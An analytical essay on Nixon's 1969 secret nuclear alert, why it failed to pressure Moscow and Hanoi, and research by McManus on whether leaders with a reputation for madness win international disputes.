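Giant Lance was the most dangerous part of the operation. On 23 October, Strategic Air Command headquarters ordered the 92nd Strategic Aerospace Wing to fly nuclear-armed bombers, starting late on the 26th. The order assigned them to an orbit over eastern Alaska, not far from an American air base. This was one of several patrol areas that the command had set up in the late 1960s to give presidents a choice of nuclear alerts in a crisis. In *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, Suri counts 18 B-52s that took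 off from the western United States on the morning of 27 October and flew for 18 hours. He describes them as "hurtling toward their targets" near the Soviet Union's eastern border, a more dramatic account than the order gives.

Kissinger did not think success was likely. The editors' notes to Wheeler (1969), *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, a document in the State Department's official history, quote two telephone calls he made on 20 October. He told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was now a 30 per cent chance. Eighty minutes later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that "something we are doing" had a 10 per cent chance and "no business succeeding". He did not name the alert in either call, but the editors believe he was talking about it.

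### Visible in Moscow, hidden at home

Wheeler's plan called for a second round of measures that would be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening". He planned to intensify the signals over the following fifteen days. Soviet intelligence would notice American ships in unusual places, bombers that had stopped flying and some units that had gone silent on the radio. None of these would look like an attack on its own, but the Pentagon hoped that together they would make Soviet leaders wonder what Nixon was preparing.

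Commanders had orders not to change the DEFCON, the American military's numbered level of readiness for war. Pentagon planners also rejected extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border, because an incident was too likely. They were trying to worry Moscow without giving it a reason to respond with force.

The American public and the allies were not supposed to notice the alert. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture*, a cable to commanders in the Pacific, spokesmen were to answer reporters' questions by saying that the military was merely testing its current readiness. If news leaked, they could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests. The alert stayed secret until the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed it in a 1983 book, and the government did not release Wheeler's file on it until 2002.

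Nixon had good domestic reasons for secrecy. He had just shelved Duck Hook, partly because he feared the protests, and the alert began in the same week as the Moratorium. But secrecy also meant he did not stake his public reputation on the threat, since he could end the alert without American voters knowing he had threatened anyone.

The commanders who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. Officers at Strategic Air Command guessed that it concerned Vietnam, because Nixon had announced a speech on the war for 3 November. Even Wheeler knew only what the White House wanted the Soviets to conclude, not why Nixon wanted this. On 6 November, a week after the alert ended, he wrote to Laird that the alert's success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes this letter,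 in which Wheeler also suggested that next time at least he, Laird and the senior commanders should be told the operation's purpose.

### What the military did with the orders

The Soviets could see only what American forces actually did, which differed from what Nixon had ordered. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), the political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri describe the operation as "loosely coupled" to his orders. They found that officials fought some orders and manipulated or ignored others, often complying only in part. Commanders carried out other orders more vigorously than Nixon had asked when this suited their own organisations. Many details of the alert therefore reflected the military's operational interests as much as the president's strategy.

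The records that Burr and Kimball collected show some of the bargaining. Laird wanted to postpone the whole test because it clashed with a long-planned Pentagon exercise, but Kissinger refused. Wheeler dropped the shadowing of Soviet merchant ships to save money, and Kissinger and Haig had to press him to restore it. The ships were particularly important to them because they were carrying supplies to North Vietnam.

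Wheeler also invited his commanders to propose further measures, and several did. Admiral John McCain, the commander in the Pacific, suggested more intelligence gathering, closer pursuit of submarines and a higher state of readiness for the fleet and air defences. General Bruce Holloway of Strategic Air Command proposed measures for the bombers. Wheeler's staff combined the suggestions into the package that the White House approved on 17 October. Much of the second round therefore came from officers who did not know what Nixon wanted to communicate to the Soviet Union.

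In 1969 thousands of people carried out Nixon's display of recklessness, which is awkward for the madman theory because it treats such a display as the leader's own act. A Soviet analyst who noticed a ship out of place could not tell whether it was there because of Nixon's anger, an admiral's training needs or a budget decision.

### The hazards

Laird was worried about High Heels, an annual rehearsal of nuclear war in which commanders around the world practised sending and receiving orders to use nuclear weapons. If it ran at the same time as the alert, the Soviets might intercept a mock launch order while watching real bombers stand down and ships fall silent. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, warned that this combination "could cause a hazardous situation". The extra radio traffic might also delay genuine messages about how the Soviets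 were reacting.

Laird agreed to cut High Heels back to officials in the Washington area, which removed much of the danger. But the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), a memorandum of 27 October, lists Soviet awareness of High Heels among the reasons analysts found it hard to tell what had caused unusual Soviet moves. The other reasons included a second exercise, in the Aegean, and crises in Lebanon and Somalia.

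Giant Lance carried a risk of accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968. It says the most harrowing moments came on airborne alert, when B-52s patrolled with live weapons. After one of these bombers crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The Giant Lance crews were also flying B-52s with live nuclear weapons, and nobody had explained to them the signal their flights were meant to send.

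While the alert was under way, Laird's staff prepared questions for his meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 20 October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting reproduces them, including what risks the continuing tests carried and whether these were manageable. No one could answer properly without knowing what the tests were meant to gain. Sagan and Suri judge that the operation produced "the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective.

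Some of this danger resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but Nixon's officials did not use the risk to coerce, as Schelling's climber uses the cliff edge. They tried to reduce the dangers they foresaw by scaling back the High Heels exercise and ruling out provocative flights. The remaining risks, such as a crash in Alaska, would have hurt Americans without pressuring the Soviets to give way.

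### Vietnam or China?

The historians who compile the State Department's official record, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, could not definitively explain why Nixon ordered the alert, even with full access to the government's classified files. *Sources*, an essay on the records behind the volume, calls the alert "a special documentary challenge" and refers only to clues about its objectives.

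The volume's editors give two explanations. In the first, Nixon wanted the Soviets to believe he was ready to launch a nuclear attack on North Vietnam, so that they would push Hanoi to negotiate. This would be compellence through a third party, and it is essentially the reading of Burr and Kimball and of Sagan and Suri. A scholarly review of the volume from ISSF, a forum on international security, also describes the alert as an attempt to intimidate the Soviets and North Vietnamese into a settlement.

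The second explanation is that Nixon was protecting China. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in March 1969, and the editors printed intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. The alert would then have been meant to deter a Soviet attack. Kissinger's memoirs offer some support. He never mentions the alert, but he writes that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China.

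The evidence for Vietnam is more direct. On 17 October, during the alert, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had told him of "signal-type activity" around the world to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam. He did not mention China. Under the instructions of 9 October, the United States was to seem to be preparing for 1 November, the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi in July. That date had no obvious connection with the Chinese border. Kissinger and Haig insisted on following ships bound for Haiphong, and Laird's staff asked whether North Vietnamese as well as Soviet sources were picking up the tests. Kissinger's outline for Duck Hook had already paired an alert with the attack on North Vietnam.

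Reports on Soviet reactions also ended up in a White House folder labelled "Vietnam – Operation Pruning Knife". This is weak evidence by itself, since a clerk might have put them there for convenience, but it fits the other evidence.

The evidence that Nixon meant the signal to protect China is mainly that the Soviet threat to China was real at the time, along with one vague sentence that Kissinger wrote years later. By then, Kissinger had reason to prefer an account in which he had helped protect China to one in which he had made a nuclear threat that failed. The record supports Vietnam as the main purpose, though Nixon may also have welcomed making Moscow hesitate to attack China.

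It is less certain what Nixon wanted the Soviets to think about him. Haldeman's diary records an intention to jar them, but a display of force might do that without making Nixon seem irrational. The instructions to the Pentagon concerned readiness for a confrontation and did not mention a president out of control. Under them, commanders were to avoid seeming threatening. The nuclear options in the September papers show that Kissinger's staff had considered using the weapons, but they don't show that the alert was meant as a message about those options.

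The link to madness comes from what Nixon and Kissinger said before and after October 1969. The earlier evidence is Haldeman's memory of the walk in 1968 and the March memorandum about getting out of control. In August 1972, Kissinger told Gardner Tucker, a Pentagon official whose notes of the conversation survive, that Nixon's approach in Vietnam and elsewhere had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy and might go much further.

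## Why did the 1969 alert not end the war in Vietnam?

The alert ended on 30 October 1969. Burr and Kimball conclude that it changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position at the Paris talks. Nixon's 1 November deadline then passed without an American attack. Several explanations for the failure are plausible, and the lack of Soviet records makes it hard to choose between them.

### What the Soviets noticed

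Kissinger had told the intelligence agencies to watch for Soviet reactions. On 22 October Wheeler reported the first clear one, saying that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. According to Burr and Kimball, the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing the manoeuvres there, presumably so that the Soviets would keep noticing them.

The day before, two Soviet missile ships heading for an Egyptian port had turned round, left the Red Sea and later joined other Soviet ships near Socotra, an island off Somalia. CIA analysts thought the Soviet ships were probably reacting in part to three American ships nearby. But an assassin had killed Somalia's president on 15 October and a coup had followed on the 21st, so the analysts saw the movements as a response to a local crisis rather than to a worldwide alert.

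The analysts explained most other Soviet moves in similar ways. One came less than two hours after Strategic Air Command stopped flying and seemed confined to the Far East, so they doubted that it was a reaction. They thought an American task force that began operating in the Sea of Japan on 16 October was enough to explain the increased Soviet activity there. Only one Communist military activity seemed clearly related to the alert, and censors have removed its description from the released memorandum. The analysts thought even that might have been a response to particular exercises or to tension in the Middle East. They saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no sign of "acute concern", and neither the Soviet press nor Soviet diplomats had reacted.

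The Defense Intelligence Agency reached much the same view a day later. The DIA's *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969) lists Soviet missile forces, air defences, ground forces and diplomacy as normal. The Soviet navy was more active. A warship was shadowing two American destroyers in the Sea of Japan, and a spy ship had left its station off Holy Loch, the American submarine base in Scotland, for waters where the carrier *Yorktown* had been operating. In the Mediterranean, the Soviet squadron was continuing the extra surveillance it had begun during a NATO exercise.

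Soviet crews therefore saw some of the alert, but nobody has shown that Soviet leaders understood these movements as parts of one operation. Burr and Kimball found no sign of such an understanding in Soviet memoirs, including those of Dobrynin and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. This is weak evidence that the leaders missed the connection, because Kissinger helped to arrange the alert and his memoirs do not mention it either.

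### Dobrynin at the White House

For a few days the White House thought the alert might be working. Dobrynin had asked to see Nixon, and on 17 October Haldeman recorded Kissinger's hope that this meant a "big break" on Vietnam.

Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 20 October, a week into the alert. Dobrynin brought Moscow's agreement to begin talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons, but no concession on Vietnam. He also conveyed a Soviet warning that trying to settle the war by force would be dangerous. Nixon complained that Moscow had done nothing to help end the war, and said relations could not improve much until it was over. Neither man seems to have mentioned the alert.

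Dobrynin's report to Moscow is the best evidence that Nixon's behaviour made an impression. Dobrynin described a president so emotional about Vietnam that he could not control himself even in front of a foreign ambassador. But he linked this to Nixon's fear that the war would ruin his presidency as it had ruined Lyndon Johnson's. Soviet leaders could have taken the report as describing a worried politician rather than a man ready to use nuclear weapons.

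Nixon did not escalate when the deadline came. In a televised speech on 3 November, he asked Americans to support a gradual withdrawal. He and Kissinger had hoped for a favourable settlement by the end of 1969, but they now adopted a slower strategy of bringing troops home while strengthening South Vietnam's army. The January 1973 peace agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, although their removal had been Nixon's main demand in 1969.

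### A signal without a demand

Soviet leaders who knew about the ships and bombers would still have had to work out what Nixon wanted them to do. No American official told them that the military activity was connected to Vietnam. Commanders had orders to make it noticeable but not threatening, and the official explanation was a routine test of readiness. Some newspapers had printed stories about such a test after the *Yorktown* and another warship suddenly cut short port visits, so Soviet readers already had an innocent explanation.

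The CIA's difficulties suggest that the signal was hard to read. Its analysts knew when the alert had begun but still struggled to identify which foreign moves were responses to it. When China went on alert at about the same time, they could not tell whether it was reacting to the Soviet Union, the United States, both or something else. Soviet analysts had a harder job because they had to interpret American moves without knowing that Nixon had ordered an alert.

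*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear weapons and coercion, cites the political scientist Robert Art's finding that governments using nuclear threats for compellence have kept them guarded or ambiguous, or left themselves room to back down. Ambiguity makes it easier for the threatener to retreat, but also for the target to do nothing.

Soviet officials could have linked the alert to Vietnam by comparing the naval reports with what Dobrynin had heard from the Americans. Kissinger had been asking him for help with Vietnam since early 1969. Dobrynin had heard Nixon's warning about the train on 27 September, and Nixon repeated his complaint in person during the alert. But officials in Moscow would have had to piece the message together quickly from separate sources. Wheeler's instructions were to show that the United States was getting ready for something on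 or about 1 November, yet American forces returned to normal on 30 October, so even someone who had understood the signal would have seen it stop just before that date.

### Did Soviet leaders think Nixon was mad?

Even a clear threat would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed that Nixon might carry it out. McManus thinks he never convinced them. She told the journalist Chakraborty in an April 2026 interview for the *Indian Express* that Nixon did not act mad consistently enough to be believed. She also said he was the Soviets' favourite American president to work with.

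Records of Dobrynin's 1969 meetings support her point about the inconsistency. On 14 May, Kissinger invited him to the White House before Nixon gave a major speech on Vietnam. Nixon wanted Moscow to have the text in advance, according to Dobrynin's record, *Memorandum of Conversation (USSR)* (1969). Kissinger also said that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided there was a "fairly reasonable interval" after an agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the image Nixon had described to Haldeman of a man so obsessed with communism that he might do anything.

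Four weeks later Dobrynin complimented the administration on its "deliberateness and precision", according to Kissinger's (1969) report to Nixon, *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*. This should have discouraged anyone trying to seem mad. Such impressions could reach the top of the Soviet government. Gromyko sent the whole Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, Dobrynin's account of his next meeting with Kissinger, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (1969).

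None of this proves what Soviet leaders thought in October. Ambassadors flatter their hosts, and the Soviets may have come to like working with Nixon only during the arms agreements and summit meetings of the 1970s. Kissinger's reasonable manner was also compatible with the madman theory, in which sensible aides confide that they cannot restrain the president. Dobrynin's report of 20 October even describes Nixon as unable to restrain himself. But this was one emotional meeting after months of careful diplomacy, and the alert gave the Soviets little reason to think that Nixon's emotion might lead to nuclear war.

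Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory could explain Soviet doubt regardless of Nixon's personality. They argue that nuclear threats are believable when a state is defending its own survival. A state trying to force an adversary to change its behavior usually has less at stake, while the political and diplomatic damage from a nuclear attack would be enormous, even against an enemy without nuclear weapons. In principle, a leader could make the threat more believable by running a risk of accidental war, but Sechser and Fuhrmann think leaders rarely do so because they prefer to stay in control.

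Nixon fits this account well. The United States would survive a defeat in Vietnam, and the Pentagon had tried to keep the risks of the alert down, which left it too cautious to make Nixon seem indifferent to the costs of war. The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman*, a review of a book by the historian James Boys, quotes another remark from Haldeman's memoir, in which Nixon said people would believe any threat of force he made "because it's Nixon". He was relying on his reputation as a fierce anti-communist, which might have persuaded the Soviets that he would bomb Hanoi but was not enough to persuade them that he would risk a nuclear war.

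### Moscow's influence over Hanoi

Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to change North Vietnam's behaviour. Kissinger wrote in a March memorandum that there was "no question" that the Soviets could play a major role in ending the war if they decided to press Hanoi. Nixon estimated that they supplied most of North Vietnam's weapons, so he assumed that they could threaten to stop.

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that Hanoi would turn to China if they cut aid. China bordered North Vietnam, and Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their own border that March. Laird warned Nixon on 8 October that the plan to bomb and blockade the North could increase Chinese political influence there if it made Hanoi depend more on Chinese supply lines. A Soviet cut in aid would probably have had a similar effect. Moscow would have abandoned an ally and helped its main Communist rival, with no guarantee that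 the war would end.

The threat was also much less frightening for Moscow than for Hanoi, because the American bombs would have fallen on North Vietnam. The Soviet Union might have lost some ships in Haiphong and would have faced some danger of a wider war, but its cities were not the stated target. Nixon was asking Moscow to give up a lot to prevent a loss that would fall mostly on North Vietnam.

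Moscow showed no hurry to help. In the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant*, from that autumn, Kissinger complains that Dobrynin had come to him with "two stupid questions", one about talks on Berlin and the other about a meeting between Nixon and Gromyko. Dobrynin still owed him an answer to a question from May.

There is no sign that the Soviets tried to sway Hanoi in October, so this evidence does not show whether they were unable or simply unwilling to do so. The difference matters for the madman theory because no threat could have succeeded if Moscow had no real influence over Hanoi, whereas a more frightening threat might have persuaded Soviet leaders who had influence but did not want to use it. The Soviets could probably have made the war harder for North Vietnam, though this would have seriously harmed their own interests.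 It is much less likely that they could have made it withdraw its army from the South.

### What Hanoi was fighting for

North Vietnam's leaders wanted to reunite the country under their rule, and Nixon's terms would have delayed this for years or prevented it. Their negotiators in Paris had said they would sit there without conceding anything "until the chairs rot", as Suri recounts. North Vietnam had already endured more than three years of American bombing under Johnson. After Nixon sent his warning through Sainteny, Ho Chi Minh wrote to Nixon in late August and still insisted that American troops leave.

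Hanoi also had reason to think it could win by waiting. Nixon had begun withdrawing American troops that summer. If Moscow passed on what Kissinger had told Dobrynin about an interval, Hanoi had even less reason to make concessions under pressure. The CIA's doubts about a blockade suggest that North Vietnam could have held out against one.

The Vietnamese government also resisted China, another nuclear power, in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that China's nuclear weapons did not help it force Vietnam out of Cambodia, although China was Vietnam's neighbor and fought a border war over the issue.

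Hanoi's refusal in 1969 does not show that it would have defied a nuclear threat it believed. Johnson's bombing had been conventional, and a government that can survive such bombing may still fear losing a city to a nuclear strike. There is also no evidence that North Vietnam's leaders noticed the alert, and the DIA found no link between military activity in the Communist countries of Asia and the American tests. The alert therefore provides little evidence of how Hanoi would have responded to a president it thought was mad.

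The events of 1972 are better evidence of North Vietnam's determination. In May, Nixon mined Haiphong and bombed the North heavily, which was much of what he had threatened to do in 1969. In that autumn's negotiations, North Vietnam dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, be removed before a settlement, but it kept its troops in the South. They stayed there even after Nixon sent B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong in December. Carrying out most of the conventional threat did not get those troops out, so hinting at it three years earlier had little chance of doing so.

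### The protests and the missed deadline

Nixon blamed the antiwar movement, writing in his memoirs that the protests had probably destroyed the credibility of his ultimatum to Hanoi. The documentary described in the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023) credits the protesters with forcing Nixon to give up his plans to escalate the war, and argues that he turned to the secret alert instead.

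Nixon's September conversations with Kissinger support the first part of that argument well. The Moratorium of 15 October gave foreign governments an obvious reason to doubt that Nixon could widen the war. Haldeman wrote in his diary that the November protest "was really huge."

But the protests explain the Soviet reaction to the alert less well. Nixon cancelled the attack in secret, and the alert ended before his 1 November deadline. The Soviets could have suspected that he was bluffing, but they could not have known it from a deadline he had not yet missed. The protests help to explain why he had only a bluff left in October, though he also had other reasons to hesitate, including Laird's advice that the bombing might not be decisive. After 1 November, his failure to act would have given Hanoi a reason to discount his next deadline, but North Vietnamese records would be needed to show that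 its leaders drew this lesson.

### Could the alert have helped in other ways?

Kissinger still defended the alert more than 35 years later. He told Suri that "something had to be done" to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help. He denied that a madman theory had ever been in operation and described the bomber flights as a warning designed to be safe. When Suri asked about the risk of nuclear war, he replied, "What were [the Soviets] going to do?" His answer makes the operation sound less reckless, but it also suggests why the alert had so little power to coerce. If the Soviets had no need to respond, they could wait for it to end.

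His description does raise a fair doubt about what the failure proves. If Nixon's officials meant the alert as an ordinary warning, or if nobody in Moscow thought Nixon irrational, the alert is a poor test of how much leverage a leader gains when others think him mad. It is better evidence of how hard it is for a sane government to convince others that its leader is mad.

Boys thinks the usual story of the madman theory makes Nixon too central. According to The Bulwark's review of his book, the same logic appeared before Nixon, especially in Dulles's brinkmanship, and later administrations returned to it. Boys also shows how carefully Nixon's team managed its signals and used intermediaries. This makes Nixon look less like a reckless eccentric and more like a president working within an American tradition. But governments can keep using a method that does not work, as Nixon's faith in the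 Korean precedent suggests, so the tradition's age is not evidence that the alert succeeded.

On 20 October, Dobrynin told Nixon that Moscow would start arms talks, and Soviet and Chinese negotiators began discussing their border. A defender of the alert could take these as signs that it had made the Soviets more interested in limiting nuclear weapons and more cautious towards China.

Both developments had earlier causes. The United States had offered the arms talks by June. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September to calm the border dispute, a month before the alert. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* traces the wider improvement in US-Soviet relations during the 1970s to the caution that both governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

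The alert may have slightly influenced decisions that were already under way. To show this, historians would need Politburo minutes or Soviet intelligence reports from October 1969 in which officials recognised the alert and changed a decision because of it. A decision made before 13 October could not be a response. If Moscow quietly pressed Hanoi, messages between the two governments should contain some trace of the pressure. The censored parts of the American intelligence reports might also help by identifying the one activity that the CIA thought was clearly related, although they would show only what Soviet forces did and not why their leaders ordered it.

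### Five conditions for a madman signal

For a madman signal to work, the target must notice it and connect it with a particular demand. The target must also believe that the leader might carry out the threat, and be able to do what he asks. The danger it avoids by complying must outweigh what it gives up. All five conditions must hold, so success is less likely than meeting any one of them. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all five would be met only about a third of the time.

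Nixon could not easily have met one of these conditions without making another harder to meet. A public ultimatum to Moscow would have made the threat and the demand unmistakable. But it would also have brought the protests he feared, and it would have made it harder for Soviet leaders to comply, because they would have had to abandon an ally publicly. A direct nuclear threat against Hanoi would have pressured the only government that could order North Vietnamese troops out of the South, but that government also had the most to lose by giving in.

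## Do leaders with a reputation for madness win more disputes?

Nixon's alert is a poor test of the madman theory because the Soviets may never have thought him mad. Leaders whom other governments did consider mad are a better test. McManus cites the political scientist Stephen Walt's remark that it is hard to find any who succeeded in foreign policy. She looked for them herself, using statistics on several hundred disputes and case studies of four leaders. Her results mostly go against the theory. The exceptions are Hitler in 1938 and, less certainly, leaders of weak states who seem only slightly mad.

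### From news reports to reputations

In the statistical analysis in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus scored leaders by how often news reports described them with adjectives that suggest madness, then grouped them by whether they had a strong reputation for madness, a slight one or none. This measures what other people believe about a leader, not his actual state of mind. The disputes that most affect her results took place between 1986 and 2010.

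One half of the study covers general deterrence, meaning whether a leader's reputation keeps others from challenging him at all. Each of its 62,384 observations pairs two leaders in a given year and records whether one of them started a militarised dispute, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. A dispute began in about 0.7% of them. The other half covers crisis bargaining. It examines whether the target resisted in 759 disputes that had already begun, where resisting means replying with military action. Targets did so in 42% of cases.

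If a reputation for madness makes threats believable, rivals should hesitate to challenge such a leader, and his targets should resist less often. To isolate the effect of reputation, one study controlled for each side's military strength, whether each side was a democracy, the distance between them and how many disputes each leader had recently started. It also used each leader's reputation from the year before, so that hostile coverage of a new dispute would not count towards the reputation used to explain it.

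### More challenges, more resistance

She found the opposite of what the theory predicts. The table shows her corrected coefficients as rough probabilities, assuming that a leader with no reputation for madness faces the average rates in her data.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that a given rival challenges him in a year | Chance that the target resists when he makes a challenge |
|---|---|---|
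| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
| Strong | 6% | 59% |

Only the 35% figure is too uncertain to distinguish from the figure for leaders with no reputation. The jump from 0.7% to 6% is the largest effect in the study. It does not seem to arise simply because leaders with a strong reputation for madness start more disputes. In the same analysis, they were not clearly more likely than others to do so, although a link did appear when raw scores were used instead of three categories.

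Leaders with strong reputations for madness still faced more challenges after McManus added reputations for resolve to the analysis. She found no clear sign that leaders known for resolve did, so a reputation for toughness alone does not explain the pattern.

The study also found, less expectedly, that leaders with a strong reputation for madness responded to challenges with force less often than other leaders did, at a rate of about 22% by the same rough conversion. Leaders expected to lash out should presumably retaliate more, so their reputation may have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

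"Resistance" in these data is an imperfect measure of whether a leader lost the dispute. A target that does not reply with force may have given in, but it may also have ignored the threat or protested through diplomats. The study therefore measures how often challenges led to a military response, and only indirectly how often leaders got what they wanted.

### How far to trust the numbers

Strong reputations for madness are rare. Leaders with such reputations account for about 0.5% of the observations on deterrence and made about 2% (14 or 15) of the 759 challenges. A few men therefore strongly influence the results. Of the 20 observations that most affect the deterrence analysis, 12 involve Saddam Hussein and another four involve the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

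McManus tested how much her results depended on extreme cases by removing them. When she dropped the 300 or so observations with the highest scores from the deterrence analysis, leaders with higher scores among the rest still attracted more challenges. The result on resistance depended much more on extreme cases. After she removed the top 1% of scores, only six disputes, the link between a challenger's score and his target's resistance was no longer statistically significant.

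News reports can also mislead because governments call their enemies mad. If an American president describes a foreign leader as a lunatic and newspapers repeat it, the leader's score rises because the United States is already hostile to him. The conflict would then be causing the reputation, rather than the reverse. To check for this, she ran versions of the analysis that left out quotations, used only sources from outside the United States, or dropped English-speaking Western countries from the data. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness attracted many more challenges in every version.

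The finding that leaders with a strong reputation for madness do worse in crisis bargaining was again less robust. Excluding quotations roughly halved the disadvantage and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging reputations over five or ten years eliminated it. The claim that a strong reputation for madness invites challenges is therefore much better supported than the claim that it makes targets resist.

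Even the better-supported claim may not be fully causal. Journalists can absorb their government's view of an enemy without quoting anyone. A leader who invades his neighbour may also gain a reputation for madness and many enemies at the same time, as Saddam did in 1990. Controlling for the number of disputes each leader had recently started deals with part of this problem, but one invasion can provoke far more hostility than that number would suggest.

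Selection could bias the results in the other direction. If timid neighbours quietly give a frightening leader what he wants before he threatens them, those successes never appear among the 759 disputes. The challenges that do appear are the ones he made against stubborn opponents, so he looks less successful than he was. To check for this bias, she estimated the start of disputes and the response to them together in a single model. She found no clear sign of it, and targets still resisted strongly mad leaders more. The odd restraint of mad leaders who were themselves challenged was no longer distinguishable from chance. However, the model cannot count unrecorded concessions, so mad leaders might still have gained some.

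### The correction

After the article appeared, McManus discovered that she had miscoded one variable, the challenger's share of the two states' combined military capabilities. Every main analysis used it, so she reran them all and published a correction. Most of her conclusions held, but her results on how military power alters the effect of a reputation for madness changed substantially. In the corrected version, a slight reputation for madness can help the leader of a relatively weak country in a crisis.

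The benefit is statistically clear only when the challenger holds less than about 40% of the combined capabilities. For a challenger with a fifth of them, the corrected coefficients imply that a slight reputation for madness would cut the chance of resistance from 42% to about 15%. A strong reputation becomes more harmful as the challenger gets stronger. For a challenger with four-fifths of the capabilities, it would raise the chance of resistance to nearly 70%. These probabilities are again rough conversions with wide uncertainty.

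McManus explains this pattern by the commitment problem, which is worse for a strong country because it can easily make further demands after winning a concession. A weaker country is less able to exploit a concession, so its leader can frighten a target into complying without making compliance look so dangerous. She concludes that a reputation for madness mainly benefits "militarily weak leaders who are perceived as only slightly mad".

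The deterrence results do not fit this explanation, because a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders who were weaker relative to the potential challenger. McManus suggests that the commitment problem may be worse between states already in conflict. If both results are right, a weak leader who seems slightly mad will be challenged more often but will meet less resistance when he challenges others.

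This advantage is narrow and rests on few cases. Leaders with slight reputations for madness made around 90 of the 759 challenges, and only some of those came from the weaker side. The results also changed substantially when she corrected a single variable, so the finding needs confirmation from other data before anyone relies on it.

### Four leaders, four kinds of madness

A score built from news reports cannot separate a leader who is fanatical about one province from one who behaves erratically about everything. McManus tried to do so in case studies published in 2019. She distinguished extreme preferences from erratic decisions, and situational from dispositional madness, and chose one leader for each of the four combinations. For each leader, she examined what opposing officials said among themselves and how it affected their decisions.

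Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 is her case of extreme preferences about a single issue. The British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote that Hitler's "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless". Neville Chamberlain had no doubt that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war. Hitler also told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want people of other races in his Reich. Chamberlain relayed this to his colleagues and said he was satisfied that Hitler was telling the truth.

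Chamberlain probably exaggerated his confidence that Hitler's ambitions were limited, because he needed his colleagues to approve the Munich agreement. Even so, McManus argues, he would have had no reason to keep raising the subject unless it mattered to the decision. This is a good argument about what British ministers cared about, but it is weaker evidence of how much Hitler gained from seeming mad, because they also feared the German armed forces and badly wanted to avoid another war.

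**Nikita Khrushchev** is her case of a leader who usually calculates but might lose control when provoked. In November 1958 he announced that he would sign a treaty with East Germany within six months, ending American, British and French rights of military access to West Berlin. The three powers would then have to leave or risk war. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". John Foster Dulles had told the National Security Council in 1956 that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and quite able to act without calculating the consequences.

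Few Western officials thought Khrushchev wanted a war over Berlin. The British ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, had assured his prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that Khrushchev, who had lost a son in the Second World War, was "a normal human being, with a normal family life". But Reilly worried that Western firmness might set off a wild emotional reaction in him. This is close to the reputation Nixon wanted, and it had some effect. The British government was ready to recognise East Germany and negotiate new terms of access to Berlin.

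The Americans held out. By March 1959 a State Department report had described Khrushchev's mood swings as deliberate. Nixon, then vice president, reached the same conclusion when he visited Moscow in July, so he knew that a shrewd opponent might see through the tactic he later hoped to use himself. Other American officials still took the danger seriously, and the government drew up plans for a fight over Berlin. But President Eisenhower accepted the risk because he thought backing down would gravely damage America's reputation and position in the world. Khrushchev disavowed his ultimatum that September without having forced the Western powers out.

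McManus also cites Seanon Wong's research on anger in the same crisis. Wong found that an outburst can influence a negotiation when it comes from a normally stoic leader. Khrushchev was not stoic, and the more often Western officials met him, the more they suspected that he was faking his anger.

Her example of a leader with extreme preferences about everything is **Saddam Hussein** in his confrontation with the George W. Bush administration. In November 2002, British defence intelligence analysts described him as "a judicious political calculator" and by no means irrational. They also thought he had a distorted sense of costs and benefits and wanted history to remember him alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both conquered Jerusalem. Bush called him a madman and doubted that the United States could keep him contained.

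In her account, this view of Saddam contributed to the invasion of Iraq in three ways. It made the mistaken reports that he had active weapons programmes easier to believe, because a man with such ambitions would want the weapons. It convinced officials that they could not deter him from using them. It also gave them a reason for war beyond weapons, since they expected to have to fight him eventually and preferred to choose the time. Saddam let United Nations inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002, but this did not prevent the invasion.

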